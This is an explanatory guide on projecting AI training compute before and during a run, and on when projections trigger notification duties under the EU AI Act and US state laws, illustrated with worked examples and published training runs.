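The record should state whether the inherited total follows the Commission's narrow definition, used for the 10^23 threshold, or the broader one used for 10^25. A base model's published figure of 7 × 10^24 FLOP may be correct under the narrow definition, which excludes synthetic data generation, but too low as a starting point for the 10^25 threshold. If generating the base model's data took another 10^24 FLOP, the total in the first example rises from 1.05 to 1.15 × 10^25, and the model passes the threshold at the end of continued pre-training instead of during reinforcement learning.

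A company that builds on another's model can ask for these figures in the licence. If the original provider will give only a total, the company should at least ask for the total's margin of error. A 30 percent uncertainty in a base model's 7 × 10^24 FLOP is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than all the reinforcement learning in the example. Careful logging in the later stages will not reduce that uncertainty.

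## Projecting the final total before and during the run

A checkpoint's record covers only the training that has already happened. To project the final total, the developer adds a forecast of the remaining work:

C_final = C_inherited + C_spent + D_remaining × c + R

- C_inherited is the compute behind any earlier weights that the run started from.
- C_spent is the compute used since then, including any private synthetic data the developer has already generated for this model.
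- D_remaining is the number of tokens the developer still plans to process, and c is the cost of each one (6N plus the attention term).
- R is a reserve for post-training and for data the developer has yet to generate.

The first two terms come from logs, and the others are forecasts. As training goes on, the developer moves tokens from D_remaining to C_spent, and it has to reduce the reserve, R, in the same way. If it generates a dataset in the fifth week but doesn't subtract the compute used from R, the projection counts that compute twice.

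Forecast errors matter less as the run proceeds. If the developer misjudges the remaining work by 20 percent, the projected total is 20 percent off at the start, about 10 percent off at the halfway point and about 2 percent off when a tenth of the work remains.

### Projecting from chip-hours

A developer can also forecast the remaining training from the cluster's schedule:

C_remaining = remaining chip-hours × 3,600 × measured FLOP/s per chip

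This replaces D_remaining × c in the projection. The European Commission allows such forecasts, since its hardware formula covers chips and hours "used or expected to be used".

A projection should use a speed that matches the phase of training still to come. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an update to a family of open models trained at the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. It reports that the speed of the 70-billion-parameter model varied between 430 and 710 tokens per second per chip, and utilization between 20 and 33 percent. A developer that measured 710 and then trained at 430 would have overestimated the remaining compute by 65 percent.

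Future chip-hours also include time when the chips aren't training the model. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, puts the 70-billion-parameter model's training at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures, downtime and the time to load weights. With such overheads, it estimates a realistic schedule at 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. Multiplying those hours by the speed during productive training gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is almost 50 percent too high and just under the European systemic-risk threshold. A developer projecting the total should therefore use the average speed over several weeks of calendar time, including the stops.

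### Fixed tokens and fixed time

The better predictor of the final total depends on what will end the run. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 120 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Without the attention term, each token takes 7.2 × 10^11 FLOP, so pre-training will take 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP. The cluster has 3,125 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so it processes 0.15 trillion tokens a day and needs 80 days.

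The table shows the effect of a change on day 40, halfway through. In one case the developer stops after 12 trillion tokens, and in the other it stops on day 80.

| Change on day 40 | Stop at 12 trillion tokens | Stop on day 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP, day 80 | 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips 10% slower | 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP, day 84 | 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips 5% faster | 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP, day 78 | 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
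| 50% more chips | 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP, day 67 | 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP |

Slower hardware delays a run with a fixed token count but doesn't change its total. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026) compares training schedules that all use 108 billion tokens on the same 384 accelerators. One schedule starts with small batches, which use the chips less efficiently, so it takes 10 percent longer but requires the same number of operations. If the developer had to return the cluster on a fixed date, the same inefficiency would reduce the total.

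Faster hardware has the opposite effects. Arcee, an American AI company, sped up the training of its Trinity Large model by roughly 5 percent when it upgraded its software during the run, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Such a gain raises the total only if the developer uses the saved time for more training. A developer that adds chips and finishes two weeks early may well be tempted to keep training.

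Once the design and token budget are settled, the token-based projection is better because it doesn't depend on speed or downtime. The chip-hour projection is better when the cluster is available for a limited time, or when the developer hasn't yet chosen the model's size.

*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes how the developers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, planned its training run around an allocation of 18 weeks on a French supercomputer. After setting some machines aside as spares, they had 384 chips, or 1,161,216 chip-hours. They assumed 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, which gives 4.18 × 10^23 FLOP, and reduced this to 3.89 × 10^23 to allow for downtime and inefficiency. They describe this margin as about 10 percent, but it is 7 percent. They then chose the model's size to fit the compute budget. They wanted 300 to 400 billion training tokens,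 which allowed roughly 160 to 200 billion parameters, and they settled on 176 billion.

Calculating both versions is useful even when the token budget is fixed, because the cluster booking limits how far the plan can grow. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer document its planned minimum and maximum training durations. In the example, 70 to 100 days would give 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that has booked the cluster for 100 days could pass the European threshold without obtaining another chip, even though its plan of 12 trillion tokens stays below it.

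### How the learning rate can fix the token count

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers raise it during a short warmup and lower it later, because smaller steps near the end improve the finished model. How they lower it determines when they have to decide how long the run will be.

The cosine schedule, long the standard choice, lowers the rate gradually over the whole run. Leaving out the warmup and assuming that the rate falls to zero, the formula is

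rate = ½ × peak rate × (1 + cos(πt/T)),

where t is the number of tokens processed so far and T is the total. As *WSM* (2025) points out, the developer has to know T in advance. In the example, a schedule set for 12 trillion tokens has fallen to 50 percent of the peak rate after 6 trillion. A schedule set for 14 trillion would still be at 61 percent. If the developer extends the run at that point, the model has already trained at rates meant for a shorter one.

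*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that a cosine learning rate schedule gives the best result at a given step only if the schedule ends at that step. After the schedule ends, the learning rate is generally too low for much further progress. The developer therefore has good technical reasons to choose the token count before training starts and keep to it.

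A constant-then-decay schedule, usually called warmup–stable–decay, holds the learning rate at its peak for most of the run and lowers it only in the last part. The developer can extend the run any time before the decay starts without having trained at the wrong rates. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) calls this schedule popular in recent large-scale systems and cites models from DeepSeek and Kimi. According to *Puro-2B* (2026), developers often don't know the total token budget at the start.

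Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026) chose the constant-then-decay schedule for a family of Japanese models partly because their token budget might change. While training the 8-billion-parameter model, they split three branches off the main run and lowered the learning rate only in the branches, which ended at 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Each branch produced a finished model, and the main run could continue unchanged.

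The team continued from the third branch with another 4.2 trillion tokens of pre-training and then 1.2 trillion of mid-training, a stage that uses more specialized data. The total was 11.7 trillion tokens, so a projection that stopped at the end of the first phase would have covered only 54 percent of it. The step counts in the team's configuration files were only upper bounds, so they didn't show the planned total either. Anyone preparing a projection should ask the people running the training when they intend to stop.

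### How much notice the decay gives

*WSM* notes that even with a constant-then-decay schedule, the developer has to choose where the decay begins and ends. The remaining token count is therefore fairly certain once the decay starts. The table shows that how early the decay starts varies widely. The table includes *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a small Tamil-language model.

| Run | Tokens before the decay | Tokens during the decay | Decay's share |
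|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 8B, first phase | 6.1 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 3% |
| LLM-jp-4 8B, second phase | 3.8 trillion | 0.4 trillion | 10% |
| *Agaram 2.5B* | 43.5 billion | 6.5 billion | 13% |
| A comparison run in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* | 72 billion | 36 billion | 33% |
| *Puro-2B* | 439 billion | 960 billion | 69% |

In the 80-day example, a decay over the last 10 percent of the tokens would settle the total eight days before the end. A decay as long as Puro-2B's would settle it 55 days before. (Puro-2B's learning rate also falls slowly before the decay, but on a schedule with no preset end.)

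A limited budget can fix the total before the schedule does. Agaram's developers had a $5,000 cap for pre-training and spent about $4,765. The learning-rate schedule allowed a longer constant stage, but they could spend only about 5 percent more.

### Published runs that changed length

According to *BLOOM* (2022), the model's developers aimed to train on 341 billion tokens, roughly the size of their dataset. They set the cosine learning-rate schedule to 410 billion tokens, which they treated as an upper limit. During training, DeepMind's Chinchilla study led them to add 25 billion repeated tokens, and the run stopped at 366 billion, before the schedule ended. The extra tokens raised total compute, estimated as 6ND, from 3.60 to 3.87 × 10^23 FLOP.

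The final figure is within 1 percent of the 3.89 × 10^23 FLOP that the team had budgeted from chip-hours. This is encouraging for chip-hour projections, but the team had chosen the model's size to fit the budget and then used nearly all of the remaining budget. A developer with more freedom to change its plans shouldn't expect to come as close.

A developer can end a run before its preset schedule finishes. The Allen Institute for AI set a cosine schedule over 5 trillion tokens for its OLMo 2 models. It stopped the 7-billion-parameter model at 4 trillion and moved on to mid-training, while the 13-billion-parameter model continued to 5 trillion. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that earlier experience had suggested a short linear decay could replace the last part of the cosine schedule with little loss in performance.

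Results during training can also end a run early. Bloomberg's developers stopped training their financial language model after 569 billion of the 709 billion available tokens because its prediction error on held-out text was no longer improving. *BloombergGPT* (2023) notes that much longer training might still have helped. It reports 139,200 training steps for the model, although the run ended at step 146,000. The developers apparently kept an earlier checkpoint, so nearly 5 percent of the steps did not contribute to the final weights.

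Such decisions are hard to predict because they depend on how engineers interpret the error curve. Galactica's developers stopped early after a small rise in error at the start of their fifth pass through the data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found similar but temporary rises in its own runs and suggests that Galactica could have improved with more training. Another team might have continued and used more compute in total.

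| Run | Preset or available tokens | Tokens used | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 341 billion | 366 billion | +7% |
| OLMo 2 7B, before mid-training | 5 trillion | 4 trillion | −20% |
| BloombergGPT | 709 billion | 569 billion | −20% |

Dataset size is a poor substitute for a token budget, because developers may repeat data or leave some of it unused. *OLMo* (2024) reports that the Allen Institute trained all its first OLMo models on at least 2 trillion tokens, one full pass through the data, and continued some of them into a second pass. Arcee prepared a mix of 20 trillion tokens for Trinity Large but trained on 17 trillion.

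These cases don't show how large forecast errors typically are, because developers are more likely to write about a plan they changed than one they kept, and none of these runs was close to today's frontier. A study comparing planned and actual compute across many large runs would be much more useful, but such studies, if any exist, are hard to find. A developer can start its own record by saving its projection before each run and comparing it with the final total.

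### Longer contexts

Longer sequences increase c through the attention term. *Agaram 2.5B* estimates that using 8,192-token sequences throughout, instead of 4,096, would have added 9 to 17 percent to the compute. The developers used the longer sequences only during the decay, which added 1 to 2 percent.

The effect is larger at the sequence lengths common in big models. Suppose the developer in the example trains on the last 1.2 trillion of its 12 trillion tokens in sequences of 131,072 tokens instead of 8,192. For a model of the standard shape with a width of 16,384, the attention term on those tokens rises from 4 to 67 percent. This adds about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6 percent of the planned pre-training.

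In a fixed-time run, longer sequences have little effect on the total. Each token takes more operations, but the cluster processes fewer tokens before the deadline. The total changes only if the longer sequences change the FLOP/s the chips achieve.

### Post-training decided late

Developers often choose the amount of post-training after seeing what the pre-trained model can do, so the early projection needs a range for R. The published shares for DeepSeek's reasoning models are a limited guide, because a company planning a large reinforcement learning stage could easily exceed them.

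The developer can instead calculate how much post-training would take the model to the threshold. In the example, pre-training uses 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves 1.36 × 10^24 FLOP for everything else. Reinforcement learning uses 10N, or 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP, per generated token, so the model would reach the threshold after about 1.1 trillion generated tokens. The team planning the reinforcement learning can probably say whether it expects to generate 100 billion tokens or 2 trillion, even if it can't give a precise number.

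The reserve should also cover data generation if the developer plans to do it during the run. Arcee's data supplier generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the datasets behind the Trinity models. Generating that many tokens with a hypothetical model of 30 billion active parameters would take at least 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. In the example, generating private data on that scale would use more than a third of the room below the threshold.

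### A run extended on day 40

By day 40, the developer in the example has processed 6 trillion tokens and used 4.32 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is improving faster than expected, and the company raises the token budget from 12 to 14 trillion. The new projection for pre-training is

4.32 × 10^24 + (8 × 10^12) × (7.2 × 10^11) = 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP.

To find the crossing date, the developer divides the compute left before the threshold by the cost per token and the number of tokens per day:

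(10^25 − 4.32 × 10^24) / (7.2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^11) ≈ 52.6 days.

Cumulative compute therefore crosses the threshold at about day 93, less than a day before pre-training ends. The projection was 14 percent below the threshold on day 39 and slightly above it on day 40. It rose because of a decision about the rest of the run, so the logs from those two days look almost the same.

The projected total exceeds the threshold by only 0.8 percent, which is well within the estimate's error, and the crossing date is just as sensitive to small errors. An attention term of 4 percent would raise the pre-training total to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and move the crossing to about day 89. Private data generation of 4 × 10^23 FLOP before the run would alone move the crossing to about the same day. Slower chips would delay the crossing, and could prevent it if the company also had a fixed end date.

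### Stating the probability of crossing

A single projected total doesn't express how unsure the developer is about the token budget or about post-training. To calculate a probability of crossing, it can list several possible token budgets, give each a probability and add a range for the reserve:

P(crossing) = Σ pᵢ × P(R > 10^25 − Cᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of each token budget, and Cᵢ is the projected total for that budget without the reserve.

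Suppose the developer considers budgets of 10, 12 and 14 trillion tokens. It expects post-training and further data generation to take between 4 × 10^23 and 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and treats every value in that range as equally likely. For simplicity, it leaves attention out of the calculation.

- With 10 trillion tokens, pre-training takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Even the largest reserve leaves the total below the threshold, so the probability of crossing is zero.
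- With 12 trillion, the reserve has to exceed 1.36 × 10^24. The top fifth of the range does, so the probability is 20 percent.
- With 14 trillion, pre-training alone passes the threshold, so the probability is 100 percent.

The table shows how the combined probability might change during the run. On day 33, the team starts discussing an extension, and on day 40 the company approves it. A week later, a firm release date makes it doubtful that there will be time to train on all 14 trillion tokens.

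| Day | Tokens processed | 10 trillion | 12 trillion | 14 trillion | Probability of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 75% | 15% | 30% |
| 33 | 4.95 trillion | 5% | 45% | 50% | 59% |
| 40 | 6 trillion | 0% | 10% | 90% | 92% |
| 47 | 7.05 trillion | 0% | 40% | 60% | 68% |

The developer's best guess on day 0 was 12 trillion tokens plus a reserve of 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure alone would not have shown the 30 percent chance of crossing the threshold.

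The people who can extend or stop the run should set the probabilities in the table, because these are judgements that can't be read from logs. Logs can still rule out some budgets. Once the run has passed 12 trillion tokens, for instance, the two lower budgets are no longer possible. The developer can update the projection weekly for routine changes in speed and token count, but should recalculate it on the day it changes the token budget, the end date or the post-training plan.

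The calculation assumes that the reserve has the same range under every token budget. This may be wrong, because a developer that extends pre-training on a promising model may also use more compute for post-training. The two stages could also compete for the same chips, so that longer pre-training leaves less time for post-training. A separate reserve range for each budget handles either case. If the compute per token is also uncertain, the developer can draw all the inputs at random several thousand times and count how often the total exceeds the threshold.

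Some models have no planned final version. Erben and colleagues describe continuous training, in which a developer keeps updating a model and its compute keeps accumulating. The developer then has to state the probability for a fixed period, such as the next six months, and extend that period at every update. A model that has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 5 × 10^23 FLOP a month would reach the European threshold in four months, although no single update would look like a large training run.

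## When a projection triggers the duty to notify

A projection above 10^25 FLOP can oblige a developer to notify the European Commission while the model is still far below that total. Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*, consolidated to 27 July 2026).

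### What starts the two weeks

The duty to notify can arise before training ends because providers can know by then whether the model would meet the threshold. According to Recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they can know this because training a large model takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider estimates the model's cumulative training compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate meets the threshold, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, the provider closely monitors actual and expected compute, and notifies the Commission if it later finds that the model has met or will meet the threshold. The estimate has to cover all the compute the provider expects to count toward the total, including post-training. In the 80-day example,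 pre-training alone accounted for 8.64 × 10^24 of the estimated 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Only two events currently trigger a notice under the guidelines. One is a total above 10^25 FLOP. The other is when another company modifies a model with high-impact capabilities using more than a third of the original compute. The Act's wording may be wider, because Article 52(1) refers to a model that has high-impact capabilities, however much compute it took. The European Commission's non-binding summary also lists the compute threshold and high-impact capabilities as alternatives. Under the guidelines, a developer that expects an efficient model to match the frontier at 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has no duty to notify, but a court could disagree.

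### Six stages of knowledge

Erben and colleagues divide the development of a model into six stages and ask at which stage a provider can be said to know the total training compute. The scaling experiments in the third stage are small training runs that help predict how the large run will behave.

| Stage | Timing relative to training | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
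| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before | Design concepts, approximate size, maximum compute available | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, preliminary plan | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Methods may still change |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
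| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of compute | Developer has already committed its resources |
| Completion | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | Final total | Too late for prevention |

They recommend notice at the fourth stage, resource commitment. By then the developer has a reliable estimate but hasn't yet used most of the compute. They admit that such an early notice gives little information about risk, because there is no model to test yet. They suggest following it with a fuller submission after training and another once the model is final. Article 52(1) doesn't require these later submissions.

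Erben and colleagues give three different timings for this point. In their table, resource commitment comes between a few days and two weeks before training. In their summary, they say that developers would typically be sure enough one to three weeks before, but then recommend notice when the company has finalized its compute allocation, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins". All three timings are rough, since they say they worked from limited public data and informal conversations with company employees.

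The difference affects whether the Commission hears about a run before it starts. A developer that becomes certain four weeks before training starts must notify at least two weeks before the start, but one that becomes certain three days before has until day 11 of training. On a cluster of 100,000 chips like those in the first section, the model would already have passed 10^25 FLOP on day 3.

How early a developer knows that a run will cross the European threshold also depends on the run's size, which the six stages don't take into account. A run on the scale of Grok 4 is so far above the threshold that the company knows during infrastructure planning. Read literally, Article 52(1) could then require notice up to a year before training. The Commission doesn't seem to go that far, since it asks for the estimate before the run without saying how long before, and treats the model's lifecycle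 as beginning when the run starts. Companies also cancel projects during infrastructure planning. The two weeks could reasonably start on the day management approves the compute for a specific run, even if that is months before training.

### The run extended on day 40

In the example, the company raised the token budget from 12 to 14 trillion on day 40, which brought the projected pre-training total to 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP. The model would cross the threshold at about day 93. The two weeks run from the decision, so the notice is due by day 54, when training will have used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

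A developer that overlooked the second half of the rule and waited until training compute crossed the threshold would calculate a deadline of day 107, two weeks after the end of pre-training.

Small errors affect the day 54 deadline much less than they affect the crossing date. Attention operations or slower chips would move the crossing date, but the deadline runs from the company's decision on day 40. A developer should therefore record when it changed the token budget, who approved the change and what the projection was on that day.

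Suppose the company returns to 12 trillion tokens on day 50, before it has sent a notice. The Act has no rule for this. The company could argue that it no longer expects to meet the threshold, but it would have to explain why it waited ten days when the Act requires notice without delay. A short notice describing both decisions would avoid the argument.

### What "reasonably likely" requires

The European Commission's test is weaker than the near certainty that "known" suggests. In its view, a provider may have to notify if it "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, though it gives no percentage for "reasonably likely". Because the test covers what a provider can foresee, a company can't escape the duty by declining to do the calculation.

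Under the Commission's procedure, a provider whose best estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP only has to monitor, even though, as calculated earlier, its model has a 36 percent chance of being over the threshold. A provider whose estimate is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify, and on the same assumptions its model has about a 62 percent chance of being over. If the two passages are consistent, "reasonably likely" must begin somewhere between 36 and 62 percent. The natural cutoff is 50 percent, since a best estimate exactly at the threshold is about as likely to be too high as too low.

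On that reading, the two weeks in the example may have started before day 40. The team began to discuss an extension on day 33, and the probability of crossing rose to 59 percent. The probability-weighted average of the possible totals was then about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. Notice would be due by day 47.

The company can argue, with good reason, that management could still have refused the extension, and that it is hard to describe a crossing as known when it depends on a decision nobody has made. Day 54 fits the Act's wording better, but the Commission will enforce its own reading first. A company in this position could draft the notice while it discusses the extension and send it on the day of approval, which would meet both deadlines.

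Erben and colleagues use a third phrase, "reasonable certainty", and ask regulators to define it. A published probability would help, but companies would then have an incentive to adjust their forecasts to fall just below it.

### An estimate just under the threshold

On day 0 the developer in the example only had to keep monitoring, despite its 30 percent chance of crossing.

Monitoring works best if the developer decides in advance which projections would lead it to notify. For example, it could commit in writing before the run to notifying as soon as the projected total exceeds 10^25 FLOP or the probability of crossing that threshold exceeds 50%. Otherwise, the people who want to extend the run will be deciding under pressure whether the extension triggers the duty to notify.

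A developer that intends to stay below the threshold can also set a cap. If the training program stops at 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the company limits post-training and data generation to 10^24, the total can't exceed 9.8 × 10^24 unless someone lifts a limit or the count is wrong. The decision to lift a limit has a date, and the two weeks can run from then. A developer whose count could be 10 percent too low would need to set lower limits.

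A company that is still unsure whether it must notify can ask the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission says the office encourages close informal cooperation during training. An informal conversation doesn't replace a notice, but it gives the company some evidence that it wasn't hiding the run.

### A crossing caused by reinforcement learning

Suppose the same developer keeps to 12 trillion tokens and finishes pre-training at 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP. Two months later it approves a round of reinforcement learning with 2 trillion generated tokens. At 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, this adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The two-week notification period starts when the developer approves the round.

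Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so the crossing may still be weeks away. If the same 3,125 chips run at a quarter of their pre-training speed, they need about 50 days to use the remaining 1.36 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten times as many chips would need five days, and the model would cross the threshold before the notice was due. Erben and colleagues expect the planning stages to be shorter too for large post-training runs, because the developer reuses an existing architecture and may need fewer scaling experiments.

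A team may not approve a number of tokens in advance, and may train for as long as the model's scores improve, so no single decision settles the total compute. The developer can then compare the compute left before the threshold with what the team expects to use in the coming weeks. Once the training run is more likely to reach the threshold than to stop before it, the two-week notification period has probably started.

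When another company does the further training, Erben and colleagues would require notice once the original and added compute together are reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. The Commission's one-third criterion for modifiers sometimes gives a different result. If a company plans to add 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B, the addition is more than a third of the original compute, so the company has to notify when it commits to the plan, not when training passes the one-third mark.

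### Continuous training

Continuous training has no single moment at which a developer commits to a final total. Erben and colleagues suggest tying notice to when the provider commits to a training regime that it projects will exceed the threshold "within a defined time-frame", but they don't say how long that time-frame should be.

The choice matters most when compute grows slowly. With a six-month horizon, the developer of the continuously trained model described earlier would have to notify immediately, because the model is four months from the threshold. If the model added only 10^23 FLOP a month, it would reach the threshold in 20 months, and the developer would have to notify after 14. With no time limit, any company that intended to keep updating its model indefinitely would have to notify immediately, however long the model would take to reach the threshold.

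The Act does not say how far ahead a company must look, so the safer course is to notify as soon as the company approves a budget that reaches the threshold. A company that approves compute one quarter at a time would then notify in the quarter before the crossing. That seems acceptable if the quarterly approvals are real decisions. But if the company has rented the chips for two years and the approvals are a formality, it could reasonably foresee the crossing much earlier.

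### What the notice must contain

Article 52(1) requires the information needed to demonstrate that the model meets the requirement. The European Commission asks in particular for:

- the estimated compute that triggered the notice, in FLOP and to two significant figures
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where precise information wasn't available.

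Rounding to two significant figures can hide whether an estimate near the threshold exceeds it. The pre-training projection of 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, but so does an estimate of 9.97 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. A provider should compare the unrounded total with the threshold and round only for the notice. The day-40 developer should also include its reserve of 10^24 FLOP for post-training and further data generation, which makes the reported figure 1.1 × 10^25.

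Erben and colleagues would ask for enough detail for the regulator to repeat the calculation. Their list includes the chips allocated to each phase, expected utilization and number format, the architecture and dataset size, assumed failure rates, and a timeline with an expected completion date. A careful developer already records most of this for its own estimate. They cite Meta's Llama 3 paper as a good example of such documentation, although it lacks complete information on the training data and gives no specific timeline.

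A provider that contests the classification during training can offer only predictions, and the Commission accepts forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling experiments. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the training techniques, the data and the tools the model will use. The provider's duties still apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again.

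### When an early notice proves wrong

Some notices will be unnecessary. If companies notified at a 30 percent chance of crossing the threshold and their forecasts were well calibrated, seven in ten of the models they reported would finish below it, compared with about four in ten if they notified at 59 percent.

Such a notice puts fairly little burden on the provider, which only has to write up an estimate that the European Commission expects it to document anyway. The duties for models with systemic risk apply from the moment the model meets the legal condition, so notifying early doesn't by itself bring them forward. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, which might worry a company with a secret project, but a model that hasn't met the condition presumably doesn't belong on the list. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets.

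Contesting early is less attractive because the Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. A model six months from finishing training is compared with today's best models, even though other models may be well ahead of it by its release. The guidelines on notification also have no procedure for correcting or withdrawing a notice, so a provider whose run ends early should write to the Commission with the final figure and ask for confirmation.

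False alarms mostly burden the regulator, which has to read the notices and may plan evaluations of models that never qualify. Erben and colleagues point out that if preparing an evaluation takes four weeks, the regulator needs at least that much warning before the model is complete. A developer that gives notice halfway through an 80-day run provides 40 days. Giving notice nine months before training adds little, and the estimate will probably change before the run starts. For a developer close to the threshold, notifying when crossing it becomes more likely than not seems a sensible compromise.

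### "Intends to use" in California and New York

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act can apply before training is finished, because both cover a developer that has begun to train a frontier model and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations.

| Law | When it reaches an unfinished run | Duties before training ends |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider can foresee that the total will probably exceed 10^25 | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
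| California, SB 53 | Training has begun and the developer intends to exceed 10^26 | Report critical safety incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Report safety incidents within 72 hours; large developers also publish their safety protocols |

Neither state law sets a deadline for reporting a compute projection, and California's transparency report isn't due until the model's release. A developer should check separately how Illinois's SB 315 treats unfinished runs.

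Tests based on intention and foresight can give different results. If every amount in the day-40 example were ten times larger, the discussion on day 33 would make a crossing of 10^26 likely, but the company wouldn't intend it until day 40. California's definition would cover the company from that day, with no two-week period. Conversely, a company that starts a run planned for 1.2 × 10^26 operations intends to use them even if it doubts that its chips will arrive on time.

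The California wording doesn't settle whether developers must report incidents that occur before a model in training reaches the threshold. The law expressly covers developers that have only started to train a frontier model, which would make little sense if the model became a frontier model only at the end. But a developer could still argue that an incident at 4 × 10^25 operations doesn't yet involve a frontier model, so reporting it is the safer course.

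### Notifications and enforcement by December 2026

If, on 2 August 2025, a provider was training or planning to train a model with systemic risk for later release, the European Commission expected a notification within two weeks, by 16 August 2025. The Commission could also designate models from 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date may be the better one because his firm represents providers, though the office could have sent the requests in batches. He reports that the office expects providers to have checked already whether their models meet the criteria for systemic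 risk, so a company that has never estimated its compute would have trouble answering.

The requests that Mondaq describes concern other duties. One group covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and the other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents.

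The Commission does not appear to have publicly fined a provider or designated a model over a missed compute notice so far. This is weak evidence that providers have complied, because companies don't usually announce their notifications and the Commission depends largely on what they report. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, criticizes the same reliance on providers' reports for the Act's most demanding duties and asks the EU to build the capacity to check compute claims. Until the EU has that capacity, a provider that underestimates its total may not hear from the Commission for a long time.
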